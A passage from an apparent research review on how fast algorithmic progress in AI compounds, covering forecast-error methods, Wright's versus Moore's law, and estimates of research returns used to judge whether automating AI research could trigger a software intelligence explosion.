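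More data from the same field or from other fields would help. Farmer and Lafond's series often have only 15 or 20 points, so they pool many technologies to learn how large forecast errors usually are. If a similar study of many benchmarks confirmed the value of K used here, the 95% interval for Atari would narrow to 5–32 months. A later study with the same approach, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), uses a formula in which estimating K multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. This factor is 2 for five changes and infinite for three, the number available for Atari.

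The same research bears on whether to measure progress by time or by effort. Wright's law, an older alternative to Moore's law, relates falling costs to total production. Nagy and colleagues (2013), quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Farmer and Lafond describe the two as roughly tied. The 2017 study found that when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too. Production tends to grow exponentially, so time and experience rise together and their effects are hard to separate in the data. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of time and research effort on algorithmic progress.

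### What forecasts of automated AI research do with these rates

Returns to research have become important in a debate about AI systems that do AI research. Better systems could speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress might accelerate even without more hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. If AI does all the research, effort I grows in proportion to software quality A, and the Jones model becomes

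growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this kind of feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning by counting papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for these fields and averages the results to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

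The forecast is very sensitive to r. If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about nine years. An r of 0.7 is well within the 90% interval for reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71).

Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates come from years when compute grew rapidly. Some gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth, as the Transformer's did, which would make r too high for a period of fixed hardware. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, which could make r too low. It is also unclear which kind of efficiency matters. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to operate a model, but the estimates of r rely on the compute needed to train one, and sample efficiency on Atari is an even less direct measure.

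Ho and Whitfill add that research needs both researchers and compute for experiments. They guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. In a standard economic model where extra researchers can only partly replace missing compute, that share divides the effective returns by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. They propose replacing such guesses with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and recording how much they improve the software.

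In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two requirements for an intelligence explosion. AI must become able to do more kinds of research tasks, and it must become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. Dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year (on a logarithmic scale) by staff growth of 0.86 gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both requirements hold in 49% of his simulations, a share he declines to call a probability. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

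Efficiency growth is also the input on which his sources differ most, by a factor of more than ten. One of the four estimates he combines is the nine-month doubling time for image recognition, and another includes only the language-model improvements that do not depend on scale. His preferred measure of efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025, but staff growth is mostly measured from late 2022. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

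In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though it seems to be growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate algorithmic progress with the training time needed to match GPT-2, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving every nine months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly estimates that learning algorithms contributed only a factor of five to a similar fall in cost. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and their split of research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. They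 found no public data on the last of these.
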